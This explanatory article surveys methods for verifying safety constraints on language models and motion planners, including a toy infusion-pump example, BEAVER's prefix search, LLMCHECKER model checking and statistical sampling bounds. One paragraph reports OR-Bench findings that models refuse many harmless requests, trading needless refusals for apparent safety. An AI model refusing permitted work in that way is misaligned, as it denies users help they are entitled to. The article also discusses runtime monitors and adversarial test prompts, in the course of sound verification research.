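# Verifying safety constraints on sequence-generating AI models in mission-critical settings

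## Sequence-generating models and the constraints placed on them

Many AI systems produce their output as a sequence. A language model writes a reply piece by piece, and a robot's motion planner lays out a path as a list of positions over time. Both usually generate output by random sampling, so the same request can give different results. Anyone using such a system where mistakes have serious consequences needs to know how likely its output is to stay within a stated limit, such as a maximum dose or a minimum distance from a person, and what kind of evidence supports the answer. Research on this question comes partly from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines, and partly from statistics, control theory and machine learning.

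### How the models generate

A *token* is the unit a language model writes, such as a word, part of a word or a number. An *autoregressive model* generates a sequence one token at a time, based on everything written so far. Each run of the network, called a *forward pass*, gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Generation ends when the routine draws a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

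Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the output. The tokens before position $t$, written $y_{<t}$, form a *prefix*. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of the whole output as a product:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

One forward pass supplies each factor, so the probability of any given sequence is easy to compute. The probability that the output breaks a rule is hard to compute because it is a sum over every sequence that breaks the rule, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different outputs of twenty tokens. The factors also depend on the sampling settings. For instance, temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw, so a probability computed at one temperature does not apply at another.

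Diffusion and flow models produce a whole trajectory at once. Fioretto's *Constraint-Aware Generative Models* lists multi-robot motion planning as a use of diffusion models under constraints. Suppose a robot's plan consists of 100 positions, one for each tenth of a second. The sampler starts from 100 random positions, or pure noise. A network trained on real trajectories computes a small correction to all 100 together, and the sampler applies it and repeats, often dozens of times, until a usable path remains. In a diffusion model, the corrections reverse a process that gradually added noise to the training examples. In a flow model, the network computes a velocity that the sampler follows from noise to data. Every position can change until sampling ends, so a path that crosses a wall halfway through may clear it by the end. The models have no built-in guarantee that it will, which Gadginmath,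 Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) identify as a critical gap for safety-critical use in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*.

### A pump command as a worked example

A simple example is a toy autoregressive model that generates commands for an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. The first token is "set" with probability 0.7, "hold" with probability 0.2 or "bolus" (a single dose given quickly) with probability 0.1. The token after "set" is 5 with probability 0.6, 10 with probability 0.3 or 50 with probability 0.1. The token after "bolus" is 5 or 50 with equal probability. A command ends after "hold" or a number. The constraint is that 50 never appears.

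The model can write only six commands, so the product formula settles the matter by hand:

| Command | Calculation | Probability | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| set 5 | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 | yes |
| set 10 | 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.21 | yes |
| set 50 | 0.7 × 0.1 | 0.07 | no |
| hold | 0.2 | 0.20 | yes |
| bolus 5 | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 | yes |
| bolus 50 | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 | no |

The probabilities of the four permitted commands add up to 0.42 + 0.21 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.88, so the probability of a violation is 0.12. Although a 50 is five times as likely after "bolus" as after "set", commands starting with "set" account for more of that 0.12 because the model starts with "set" much more often.

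### Specifications, safety properties and detectors

A *specification* is a constraint written precisely enough for a program to decide whether a sequence meets it. For example, "The token 50 never appears" is a specification, but "Never give a dangerous dose" is too imprecise to be one.

The pump's rule is also a *safety property*, which specifies that something bad never happens, so once a prefix breaks it, no continuation can repair it. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, expresses the simplest such rules as "always $\varphi$", written $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ holds at every position. For the pump, the formula is $\mathbf{G}\,(y_t \neq 50)$. Rules about order can also be safety properties. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that authentication must precede data access; if an AI agent reads the data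 first, logging in afterwards does not help. (The paper uses "safety property" more loosely than most of the formal-methods literature, for any temporal-logic formula about an agent's plan.) A rule that the command must eventually contain a dose is different. The prefix "set" does not yet satisfy it, but a dose can still follow, so the rule is broken only if the command ends without one.

Later tokens cannot undo a violation, so a program can stop reading at the first token that breaks a rule. A prefix that breaks no rule doesn't guarantee that the full sequence will comply. For example, "Bolus" breaks no rule, but half of its continuations do.

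Some formal constraints limit an average instead of applying to every output. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a framework called a constrained Markov decision process, in which the language model is a policy for choosing the next token and harmful language carries a cost. The usual constraint in this framework is a ceiling on the *expected* cost. If each 50 has a cost of 1, the pump model's expected cost is 0.12, so it meets a ceiling of 0.15. But it fails a requirement that no command it can write contain 50. Both requirements are precise, but a reader told only that a model "satisfies its safety constraint" cannot tell which kind is meant.

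Verification also needs a *detector*, the program, classifier or person that decides whether an output violates the specification. For the pump, comparing strings is enough. For "the reply does not incite harm", developers have to train a classifier or ask people, and both make mistakes, so a bound computed with that detector applies only to how often it flags an output. Exact rules can fail too. If the pump model wrote digits as separate tokens, fifty would come out as 5 followed by 0, and a detector looking for the single token 50 would miss it.

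An earlier problem is that a specification may not capture what its author wanted. "Bolus 5" meets the constraint but could still harm a small child. Automatic translation from ordinary language does not reliably solve this problem. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. These percentages come from one benchmark and one target language, so they may not apply elsewhere, but the failure would be easy to overlook because a mistranslated rule can still be a valid formula.

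### Testing, verification and enforcement

Testing means running the model and inspecting its outputs, but a small test can miss violations. If each pump command has a 0.12 probability of being 50, which breaks the rule, a tester who checks ten commands has a $0.88^{10}$, or about 0.28, probability of seeing no violation. Larger random samples support a *statistical guarantee*, a limit on a probability that holds with a stated confidence over the sample taken.

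Verification means reasoning about every case in a stated set. The table above is a small verification that covers all outputs for one prompt. A different patient record in the prompt would change the probabilities, and the 0.88 would no longer apply. Other methods cover every input in a region, but only for one evaluation of the network. Papers may call either kind of result "verified".

A verification method is *sound* if it never approves a model that violates the specification, and *complete* if it approves every model that satisfies it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "cannot tell" is sound but useless, and one that approves everything is complete. For probabilities, the equivalent of a sound verdict is a *sound bound*, a limit proven not to lie on the wrong side of the true value. In the pump example, the model gives permitted commands a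 total probability of 0.88, so "at least 0.80" is a sound but loose bound, and "at least 0.90" is false. Given enough computation, a complete method can tighten its bounds until they meet at 0.88. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while also capturing the meaning of the requirement and leaving the agent useful.

Enforcement changes the system's output. *Constrained decoding* blocks tokens that would break the specification at each step of generation, so the pump model could never generate 50. A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that checks finished outputs and blocks or replaces those that fail; it might replace "set 50" with an alarm. With a correct detector, either method raises 0.88 to 1. Neither provides evidence that the replacement is the right command, and blocking a dose can itself harm a patient who needs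 the drug.

The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* (2025), which records discussions among some eighty researchers and programme officers, describes the limits of verification methods. Testing provides no formal guarantee, while formal verification does but scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. Statistical methods give only probabilistic guarantees. A monitor that checks outputs during operation usually has no correct answer to compare them with.

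### Mission-critical use and one research programme

A use is *mission-critical* when a software failure would defeat the purpose of the whole operation, or do serious harm before anyone could step in. The term overlaps with "safety-critical", which concerns harm to people or property, but a space probe that permanently turns its antenna away from Earth ends its mission without injuring anyone. "Mission-critical" describes the use, not the model. The toy model's 0.12 chance of producing a 50 would be a nuisance in a program that writes exercises for nursing students, but on a ward that issues a hundred commands a day, about twelve would contain a 50. Participants at the workshop gave the example of a robot that spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. For mission-critical uses, a developer normally has to supply a safety case, a structured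 argument that the system is acceptably safe for that use.

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures opened a funding programme for research on such systems. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), covered fields including healthcare, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines. Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, identify the assumptions about its environment under which the safety properties held, and plan how to validate their methods. NSF acknowledged that verifying a guarantee for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible", and it accepted analysis backed by experiments without requiring proof. These experiments often used data generated to represent realistic but pessimistic conditions. The call excluded research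 on securing systems against adversaries, which is a large omission for language models.

In the programme's first round NSF announced $10.9 million for eleven projects. One of them, "Verifying and Enforcing Safety Constraints in AI-based Sequential Generation", went to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Cho-Jui Hsieh leads it at UCLA, with Kai-Wei Chang, and Huan Zhang leads it at Illinois. (The programme later made a separate $800,000 award at Illinois, to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang, for work on certifying foundation models, as Adams (2024) reports in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*.)

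According to NSF's summary, the UCLA–Illinois team aims to develop algorithms that assess the safety of AI programs under various scenarios, to provide assurance of their behaviour in mission-critical situations, and to prevent bias and discrimination. The summary presents the last of these as a result of the same analysis, along with fewer unexpected failures and greater public trust. Extending the analysis to bias is a bigger step than it looks, because equal treatment of two groups is a *relational property* and can be judged only by comparing several outputs, whereas a single command is enough to break the pump's rule.

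*Formal and Empirical Robustness of Control Systems and LLMs* (Hsieh, 2025) presents two rather separate bodies of work from the project. The formal half centres on Alpha-Beta-CROWN, a toolbox for proving that a neural network's output meets a constraint for every input in a given region. It computes limits on the values that each layer can produce. If those limits are too loose to show whether the constraint holds, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, a step known as branch-and-bound. The toolbox won the international competition for neural network verification every year from 2021 to 2024.

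Hsieh identifies one extension, support for functions beyond ReLU networks, as part of the NSF project. ReLU is a common component that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. NSF's public repository lists *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2025) under award 2331967. In that paper, Shi, Jin and colleagues develop GenBaB, a framework that extends branch-and-bound to networks with curved functions. Earlier work had mostly dealt with functions made of straight pieces. Zhang has also worked on control elsewhere. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik train controllers with the aim of having a verifier prove them safe.

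These tools analyse a network as a fixed function from input to output. For the pump, such a tool might prove that the probability of 50 after "set" stays below 0.15 for every patient weight between 60 and 80 kilograms. That result would be useful, but it covers only a single forward pass. Someone would still have to combine the passes and add up the probabilities of the commands, which is easy for six commands but infeasible by brute force for $10^{94}$.

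Hsieh's evidence on language models is empirical. OR-Bench, a benchmark which includes 80,000 seemingly toxic prompts, measures how often models refuse harmless requests. Across models, refusal rates for safe and toxic prompts had a correlation of 0.878, from which Hsieh concludes that most models simply trade more needless refusals for greater safety. This suggests that much of what looks like obedience to a constraint is a general tendency to refuse. However, the correlation was measured on chosen prompts and does not bound any probability. Bias is also part of this empirical work, since Hsieh lists it with jailbreaks, watermarking and faithfulness under the trustworthiness of language models, not among the properties that the verification toolbox proves.

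## Guaranteed bounds from searching the possible outputs

The toy pump model can write only six commands, so a person can list them all and add up the probabilities of the permitted ones to get 0.88. Nobody can list every possible output of a real language model, but a program can examine some of them, track exactly how much probability they cover, and use this to compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that an output is permitted.

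### The tree of possible outputs

All the outputs a model can give to one prompt form a tree. The root is the prompt alone. Each branch from the root adds a possible first token, each branch from there adds a second, and so on until the text ends. Every node is therefore a prefix, and one forward pass on that prefix gives the probability of every branch leaving it.

Even the first few levels of the tree of possible outputs are too large to cover. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, which is typical of recent models, a program running five forward passes a second would need about eight hours to cover all two-token outputs and more than 140 years to cover all three-token outputs.

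The probability is spread very unevenly over the tree. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) measured this on 153 prompts. In Google's Gemma models, the three most likely next tokens together had more than 90% of the probability on average, while Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach the same share. A search that visits a tiny part of the tree can therefore account for much of the probability, at least while outputs are short. For example, if every token in a reply had a probability of 0.9, a 16-token reply would have a probability of 0.19, and a 32-token reply would have a probability of 0.03.

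### Searching the likeliest prefixes first

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier built on this idea at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. For a given prompt, model and detector, the verifier computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's reply meets the specification. The May 2026 version handles safety properties, so it can drop a prefix as soon as that prefix violates the specification.

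BEAVER stores the prefixes that obey the rule in a *trie*, a tree in which sequences share their common beginnings, so that "set 5" and "set 10" both hang from a single "set". The outer edge of the trie is the *frontier*. It holds finished outputs that obey the rule and open prefixes, which obey it so far but could still go either way. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with the empty output as the only open prefix, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
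2. Pick the open prefix with the highest probability and run one forward pass on it.
3. Check each one-token extension with the detector. Discard the extensions that break the rule, and add the others to the frontier as finished outputs or open prefixes.
4. Recompute the bounds, and go back to step 2 unless they are close enough together or the budget of forward passes has run out.

The lower bound adds up the finished outputs. The upper bound also includes everything that the search has not settled:

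$$P_{\text{low}}=\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{finished}}P(y\mid x)$$

$$P_{\text{high}}=P_{\text{low}}+\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{open}}P(s\mid x)+M$$

Here $M$ is the probability of branches that the program set aside without examining them. In the pump example it is zero, and three forward passes settle the matter:

| Forward pass after | Finished and permitted | Discarded | Still open | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
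| nothing | hold (0.20) | none | set (0.70), bolus (0.10) | 0.20 to 1 |
| "set" | set 5 (0.42), set 10 (0.21) | set 50 (0.07) | bolus (0.10) | 0.83 to 0.93 |
| "bolus" | bolus 5 (0.05) | bolus 50 (0.05) | none | exactly 0.88 |

After the first pass, "set" and "bolus" might both lead only to permitted commands, so the upper bound is still 1. The program takes "set" next because it has the larger probability, and that pass closes most of the gap between the bounds. The upper bound equals one minus the probability of the violations found so far, so it drops to 0.93 when the program finds "set 50".

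### Why the bounds stay sound

The lower bound cannot be too high, because it includes only finished outputs that the detector has approved, and it counts each one once. The upper bound cannot be too low, for two reasons. First, the search never drops a permitted output. Under a safety property, every prefix of a permitted output is also permitted, so when BEAVER extends a prefix, every permitted output that begins with it either is now complete or begins with one of the new, longer prefixes. Second, Wadhwa and colleagues prove as a lemma that a prefix is at least as probable as all its finished continuations combined, because the model has to write the prefix before any of them. The bounds are therefore sound after every forward pass, and a user can stop the search at any time.

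The argument fails for other rules, such as a requirement that a command eventually contain a dose. A program that discarded "set" for lacking a dose would also discard "set 5" and report a false upper bound. Another version of the paper avoids this problem by running the detector only on finished replies, which allows any deterministic detector.

That version also has a proof that, for any small probability threshold, no other search order can resolve every prefix above the threshold in fewer forward passes. A prefix is never more probable than the shorter prefix it extends, so a search from most to least probable reaches everything above the threshold before using a pass on anything below it. The result is limited because resolving every prefix above the threshold can still leave much of the probability unresolved. With a threshold of 0.0001, five thousand unresolved prefixes could together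 hold half of it.

In practice BEAVER also has to prune, because a single forward pass can produce 150,000 extensions. At each step it keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of 500, and it keeps at most 10,000 open prefixes at a time. It adds the probability of everything it drops to $M$. The upper bound includes $M$, as though every dropped branch were harmless, and the lower bound leaves it out. The bounds stay sound, but the gap between them can never shrink below $M$. If BEAVER had dropped "bolus" in the first step of the pump example, $M$ would be 0.1 and the bounds would stay at 0.83 and 0.93.

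### Results on privacy, code and toxicity

Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on twelve open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, at temperature 1. The search used up to 100 forward passes per prompt and stopped early if the bounds came within 0.01 of each other.

The privacy task used 100 prompts that asked for the email address of a person in the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. A reply of up to 16 tokens broke the rule if it contained an address from a list of known leaks. In the code task, the models continued 204 unfinished Rust programs by up to 32 tokens, and a detector looked for known patterns of insecure code. The toxicity task used 318 prompts from the most toxic part of a standard collection, and a classifier, Detoxify, scored replies of up to 32 tokens. A fourth task, on stereotypes, allowed replies of up to 48 tokens. The code and toxicity prompts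 came with instructions meant to provoke bad output, so the results do not describe ordinary use.

The main measure is the share of prompts with an upper bound below 0.9. On each of those prompts BEAVER has proved that the model breaks the rule more than 10% of the time. The table gives this share for six of the models, with the average number of forward passes in brackets:

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
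|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.0% (99.0) | 7.8% (98.6) | 5.7% (98.5) |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0% (11.0) | 43.6% (92.0) | 0.0% (70.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (15.6) | 45.1% (96.1) | 57.9% (85.9) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.0% (24.1) | 57.4% (85.9) | 50.0% (87.5) |
| Phi-4-14B | 57.0% (82.5) | 13.7% (98.6) | 0.0% (99.0) |
| Phi-4-mini-4B | 53.0% (91.8) | 5.4% (98.6) | 0.0% (99.0) |

On privacy, eleven of the twelve models fall between 53% and 69%. Results vary much more on the other two tasks, from 5% to 57% on code and from 0% to 65% on toxicity. Model size explains little of this variation. Gemma-3-4B did worse than Gemma-3-12B on toxicity (65.4% against 50.0%) but better on code (40.7% against 57.4%). Wadhwa and colleagues point out that a buyer who saw only an average over the tasks would miss differences like these.

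For the toxicity figures, Wadhwa and colleagues treat a reply as a violation as soon as any prefix scores above 0.5 on Detoxify. This rule turns "the reply is toxic" into a safety property, which it is not naturally, because Detoxify's score can fall as a reply grows. A reply that opens by repeating an insult and then rejects it could therefore count as toxic, even if the classifier would pass the finished text.

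They also compared BEAVER with a sampling verifier, which draws whole replies at random, checks each one with the detector, and adds its exact probability to the permitted or the forbidden total. Its bounds are as sound as BEAVER's, but it wastes computation because drawing the same reply again adds nothing to either total. To reach 0.88 on the pump, it would need at least eleven forward passes (one for "hold" and two for each of the other five commands), and more if it drew any command twice.

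The sampling verifier certified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER on the longer tasks, even with about 1,000 forward passes per prompt, ten times BEAVER's budget. Averaged over six models, BEAVER certified 25.0% of the code prompts as risky and the sampling verifier 8.8%. On toxicity the averages were 10.3% and 4.0%, although about 70% of that difference comes from one model, Gemma-3-12B. On privacy, which has a 16-token limit, BEAVER did no better than the sampling verifier, with 54.5% compared to 54.7%.

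In the experiment, BEAVER beat a sampling verifier that also gives guaranteed bounds. It was not tested against ordinary statistical estimates, which accept a small chance of being wrong, so the experiment doesn't support Wadhwa and colleagues' broader conclusion that ad-hoc sampling is the wrong basis for assessing risk, whatever the budget. A thousand tokens make about thirty replies of 32 tokens. If half of those were toxic, a statistician would be very confident that the true rate exceeded 10%. The sampling verifier cannot establish this, because it adds up only the exact probabilities of the replies it has seen, and thirty long replies may together account for almost none of the total probability.

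### Why risk is easier to certify than safety

To prove that a prompt is risky by this measure, the search has to find violations whose probabilities total more than 0.1. It can confirm each violation at the token where it occurs, perhaps the third. To prove that a model obeys the rule at least 90% of the time, the search has to find permitted, finished replies whose probabilities total at least 0.9. A reply is finished only when the model ends it or it reaches the length limit. Completing a 32-token reply from the start takes 32 forward passes, so a budget of 100 covers about three replies that differ from the first token onwards. When a model spreads its probability over hundreds of harmless wordings, BEAVER will run out of passes without proving either result.

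This changes how to read the zeros in the table. On toxicity, both Phi-4 models score 0.0% and average 99.0 passes, which means that the search used up its budget and the bounds never closed. No prompt was proved risky, but the score does not establish that any prompt was safe. Qwen3-4B also scores 0.0%, but it averages 70.8 passes, so the bounds must have closed on some of its prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the low scores of Llama-3.2-3B, which looks like the safest model overall, may also come from wide bounds, and that tighter bounds would probably reveal more risk.

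Pruning also limits the guarantee, because pruned probability never enters the lower bound. The average pruned probability per prompt was 0.020 on privacy, 0.035 on toxicity and 0.081 on code. For a prompt with 0.081 in $M$, the best possible guarantee is a violation probability of at most 8.1%, even with unlimited passes.

When Wadhwa and colleagues varied their pruning to keep between 90% and 100% of the probability at each step, the number of risky prompts changed by at most three. But this count depends only on the violations found, which are mostly among the more likely branches. Keeping only 90% could leave a tenth of the probability unchecked at the first step, which would weaken a safety claim, and the count of risky prompts would not reflect this.

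The lower and upper bounds nearly meet when a model puts most of its probability on a short answer. BEAVER bounded the probability that a model would give the right formula for a school mathematics problem. For Qwen3-4B, the bounds averaged 0.343 and 0.356 over 100 problems, after about 25 forward passes per problem. The sampling verifier used about twice as many passes and ended with 0.341 and 0.433. Reasoning models are much harder to cover because they write a long chain of thought before they answer. The other version of the paper samples the chain of thought and bounds only the short answer that follows, so the guarantee is conditional on that chain.

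Lower temperatures also tighten the bounds, because they shift probability towards the most likely tokens. On the code task, BEAVER certified 68 of 204 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B at temperature 1 and 110 at temperature 0.33. The main results give 89 for the same model at temperature 1, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute the rise from 68 to 110 to tighter bounds, but the model could equally be writing insecure code more often at the lower temperature, since temperature changes the true probability of insecure code as well as the search.

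Running time is not much of an obstacle, averaging between 9 and 19 seconds per prompt on two graphics processors. Access is a bigger one, since the method needs the full list of token probabilities at every step. Anyone can get that list from an open-weight model, but usually only the developer can get it from a closed one. Each result covers only one prompt, although Wadhwa and colleagues combine BEAVER with random sampling of prompts to draw conclusions about a whole distribution of them.

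### Fixed cut-offs and a model checker

LLMCHECKER, a tool Gross and colleagues developed at Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo, fixes how much of the tree to build before it looks for violations. The user supplies a starting text, a number of tokens $L$, and a scoring program that turns any text into a whole number, such as its similarity to a protected passage. At each prefix, LLMCHECKER takes the next tokens, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to a threshold $\alpha$ or there are $k$ of them. The user sets both limits. All other tokens go into a single "rest" state, where the process stops. The tool repeats this for every prefix it has kept until the texts are $L$ tokens long.

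The result is a *Markov chain*, a system in which the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state. A language model fits this description if each state contains all the text so far. LLMCHECKER passes the chain to Storm, an existing *model checker*, a program that computes whether a formal model satisfies a property, or with what probability. The user writes the property in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express questions such as "what is the probability of ever reaching a text with a similarity above 90?"

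Storm's answer is exact for the chain, but it can be badly wrong for the model, because the chain leaves part of the model out. In the pump example with $\alpha = 0.8$, LLMCHECKER would keep "set" and "hold" as first tokens, since their probabilities add up to 0.9, and send "bolus" to the rest state. After "set" it would keep 5 and 10, whose probabilities also add up to 0.9, and send 50 to the rest state. Storm would then report that the probability of a 50 is exactly zero. The true probability is 0.12, all of it within the 0.17 sent to the rest states. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the tool would keep every branch and get the right answer.

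*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cut-offs and calculates how much probability they can discard. If every step reaches the threshold $\alpha$, the kept texts of $L$ tokens have a total probability of at least $\alpha^L$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and five tokens, this is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. Up to about two thirds of the probability may therefore lie outside the chain, so a result of zero does not exclude violations. Several of LLMCHECKER's queries about gendered words used these settings and returned 0.0000.

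If a step hits the limit of $k$ tokens before it reaches $\alpha$, even that minimum is no longer guaranteed. This happened in at least one of LLMCHECKER's experiments, a two-token query on Gemma-2B with $\alpha = 0.9$. With $k = 9$, the chain had 499 states and the answer was 0.004. When Gross and colleagues raised $k$ to 32,000, the chain grew to 9,637 states and the answer rose to 0.005. The extra states show that nine tokens were not always enough to reach 90%.

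In the copyright experiment, the starting text was "Lolita, light of my life," from the opening of Nabokov's novel, and the property was a similarity score above 90 after five more tokens. The computed probability was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for Gemma-2B, and Gross and colleagues conclude that the larger model comes closer to the original. The settings were $\alpha = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, so the kept texts have a total probability of at least $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, provided that five tokens were enough to reach 0.9 at each step. The discarded texts, with a total probability of up to 0.41, could contain more copies, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.74 for Gemma-7B and from 0.06 to 0.47 for Gemma-2B. Because these ranges overlap, Storm's results do not prove the ranking. I think it is probably right, but this is a judgement about how models memorise: a model that has memorised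 a famous line should give its words a high probability at each step.

Other settings give even weaker guarantees. For a query about readability over ten tokens, Gross and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.6$, which guarantees coverage of only $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6% of the probability. For a query about sentiment, they describe Llama 2's continuations of "The exam was" as predominantly negative, yet the computed probabilities are 0.01 for clearly positive text and 0.003 for clearly negative text. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and four tokens, the unexplored outputs could hold up to 0.34 of the probability, far more than either figure.

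Reporting the rest state's probability next to each result would solve most of this. When the question is whether something ever happens, adding that probability to Storm's answer gives a sound upper bound, much as BEAVER does with $M$. Kapoor and colleagues likewise assign the discarded probability to a transition into an "unknown" state and leave the other probabilities unchanged.

The number of states and the running time vary greatly with how widely a model spreads its probability. The copyright chains had 1,843 states for Gemma-2B and 1,823 for Gemma-7B. Building them took 92 and 138 seconds, and Storm needed less than a second for each. A five-token query on Mistral-7B, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $k = 15$, produced 260,351 states. Encoding that chain took more than six hours, and loading and checking it took another seven. One reason is that LLMCHECKER applies the same cut-offs everywhere,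 so it explores the continuations of an unlikely first token as thoroughly as those of a likely one. BEAVER avoids this by keeping prefixes in a single queue ordered by probability.

A model checker may not be needed for questions about finished texts. Each text has its own state, so the chain is a tree, and one can add up the probabilities of the texts that qualify, as Kapoor and colleagues do. PCTL is more useful for questions about what happens during generation, such as whether readability stays above some level at every step.

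### A lower bound from an unproven search

A search can also target violations directly. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses such a search to compute a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply. The search chooses which prefix to extend using a score that combines the prefix's probability with an internal network signal that harmful text may follow. This signal is a heuristic, and nobody has proved that it guides the search toward harmful replies.

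The bound is still sound. When the detector flags a prefix, the program adds the exact probability of that prefix to a running total and explores it no further. The total includes only real violations, each with its true probability, so it cannot exceed the probability of all violations. A misleading signal sends the search to the wrong places and makes the bound too low to be useful, perhaps zero, but it cannot make the bound false. In the pump example, finding only "bolus 50" would prove a violation probability of at least 0.05, and finding only "set 50" would prove at least 0.07. BEAVER's upper bound contains the same information, since it equals one minus the total probability of the violations found.

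Nazeri and colleagues tested this on three models, Phi-4 and two versions of Llama 3, using requests for dangerous or criminal help. Each run had a budget of 1,000 tokens, with replies of up to 128 tokens. The detector was usually a list of forbidden words, so "harmful" is a rough label. One list included "fire" and "gun", and a refusal might well contain either word.

In the first five experiments, which covered fifty combinations of prompt, model and settings, sampling found no violations and so gave a lower bound of zero. The search gave a non-zero bound in 48 of the fifty. Most of these bounds are extremely small. They range from below $10^{-39}$, which is too small to affect any practical decision about risk, to $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$, or about one reply in 750,000. A language model gives every token some probability, so harmful replies are always possible unless the sampler excludes unlikely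 tokens. The experiments kept only the ten or twenty most likely tokens, so a non-zero bound shows that some harmful replies remain possible under that restriction. The search also finds the harmful replies themselves, which developers can use in further training.

Taking a small lower bound as evidence of a small risk would be a worse mistake, because this method can prove that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues note this limitation in the version of their paper that discusses the method. They also report that the method certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did with the same budget per prompt.

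Two further experiments by Nazeri and colleagues show how far the bound can fall below the true rate. In one, Llama-3.1-8B broke the rule in 10% of sampled replies at temperature 1, with a Clopper–Pearson interval (a standard confidence interval for a proportion) of 2.7% to 23.5%. For the same model and settings, the search proved only that the rate was above $5.7 \times 10^{-16}$. The bound was so low because the violations were spread over a vast number of different replies, and a search has to find these one at a time and add up their tiny probabilities. In a random sample, each violation counts as one reply out of a few dozen, however improbable its exact wording.

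## Statistical guarantees from sampled outputs

A tester can estimate how often a model breaks a safety rule by sampling its outputs and counting the violations. This works even when the violations could be worded in a vast number of ways, and it works on closed models because it needs only their outputs. The guarantee holds only for the conditions under which the tester drew the sample.

### What a clean sample proves

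Suppose a model breaks a rule with probability $p$ on each run, independently of the other runs. The probability that $n$ runs produce no violations is $(1-p)^n$. For the pump model, where $p = 0.12$, the probability that twenty commands all follow the rule is $0.88^{20} \approx 0.08$.

A tester who does not know $p$ can use the same formula in reverse. After $n$ clean outputs, the tester looks for the violation rate at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

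$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. If the rate were above $3/n$, a clean run of $n$ outputs would have a probability below 5%, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. The 95% describes the method. A tester who always follows this rule makes a false statement at most 5% of the time. After 20 clean pump commands, the exact limit is 0.139, and the pump model's true rate is below it. After 24, the limit is 0.117 and the statement is false, because the true rate is higher, but the probability that the pump model produces 24 clean commands in a row is only 0.047.

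*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies this calculation to a program that translates plain English into SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems. The program revises each translation until a checker finds no errors. It succeeded in all 604 test cases, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. The limit applies to the mixture of four language models in the test. If each model handled a quarter of the cases, the limit for any one of them would be about 2%, because it would be based on only 151 cases. A translation that passes the checker can still describe the wrong system.

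The rule requires many trials when the permitted failure rate is small. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) allowed up to 100,000 evaluations, and two models had no failures on several question templates, so their failure rates there could not be estimated. If those evaluations were a random sample, they would support an upper limit of about three failures in 100,000. Failure-rate targets in aviation are stricter than that.

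### When some outputs fail

With $x$ violations in $n$ trials, the standard tool is the *Clopper–Pearson interval*. Nazeri and colleagues use it for the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. For a confidence of $1-\delta$, its two ends solve these equations:

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_{\text{low}}^{\,k}(1-p_{\text{low}})^{n-k}=\frac{\delta}{2} \qquad\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_{\text{high}}^{\,k}(1-p_{\text{high}})^{n-k}=\frac{\delta}{2}$$

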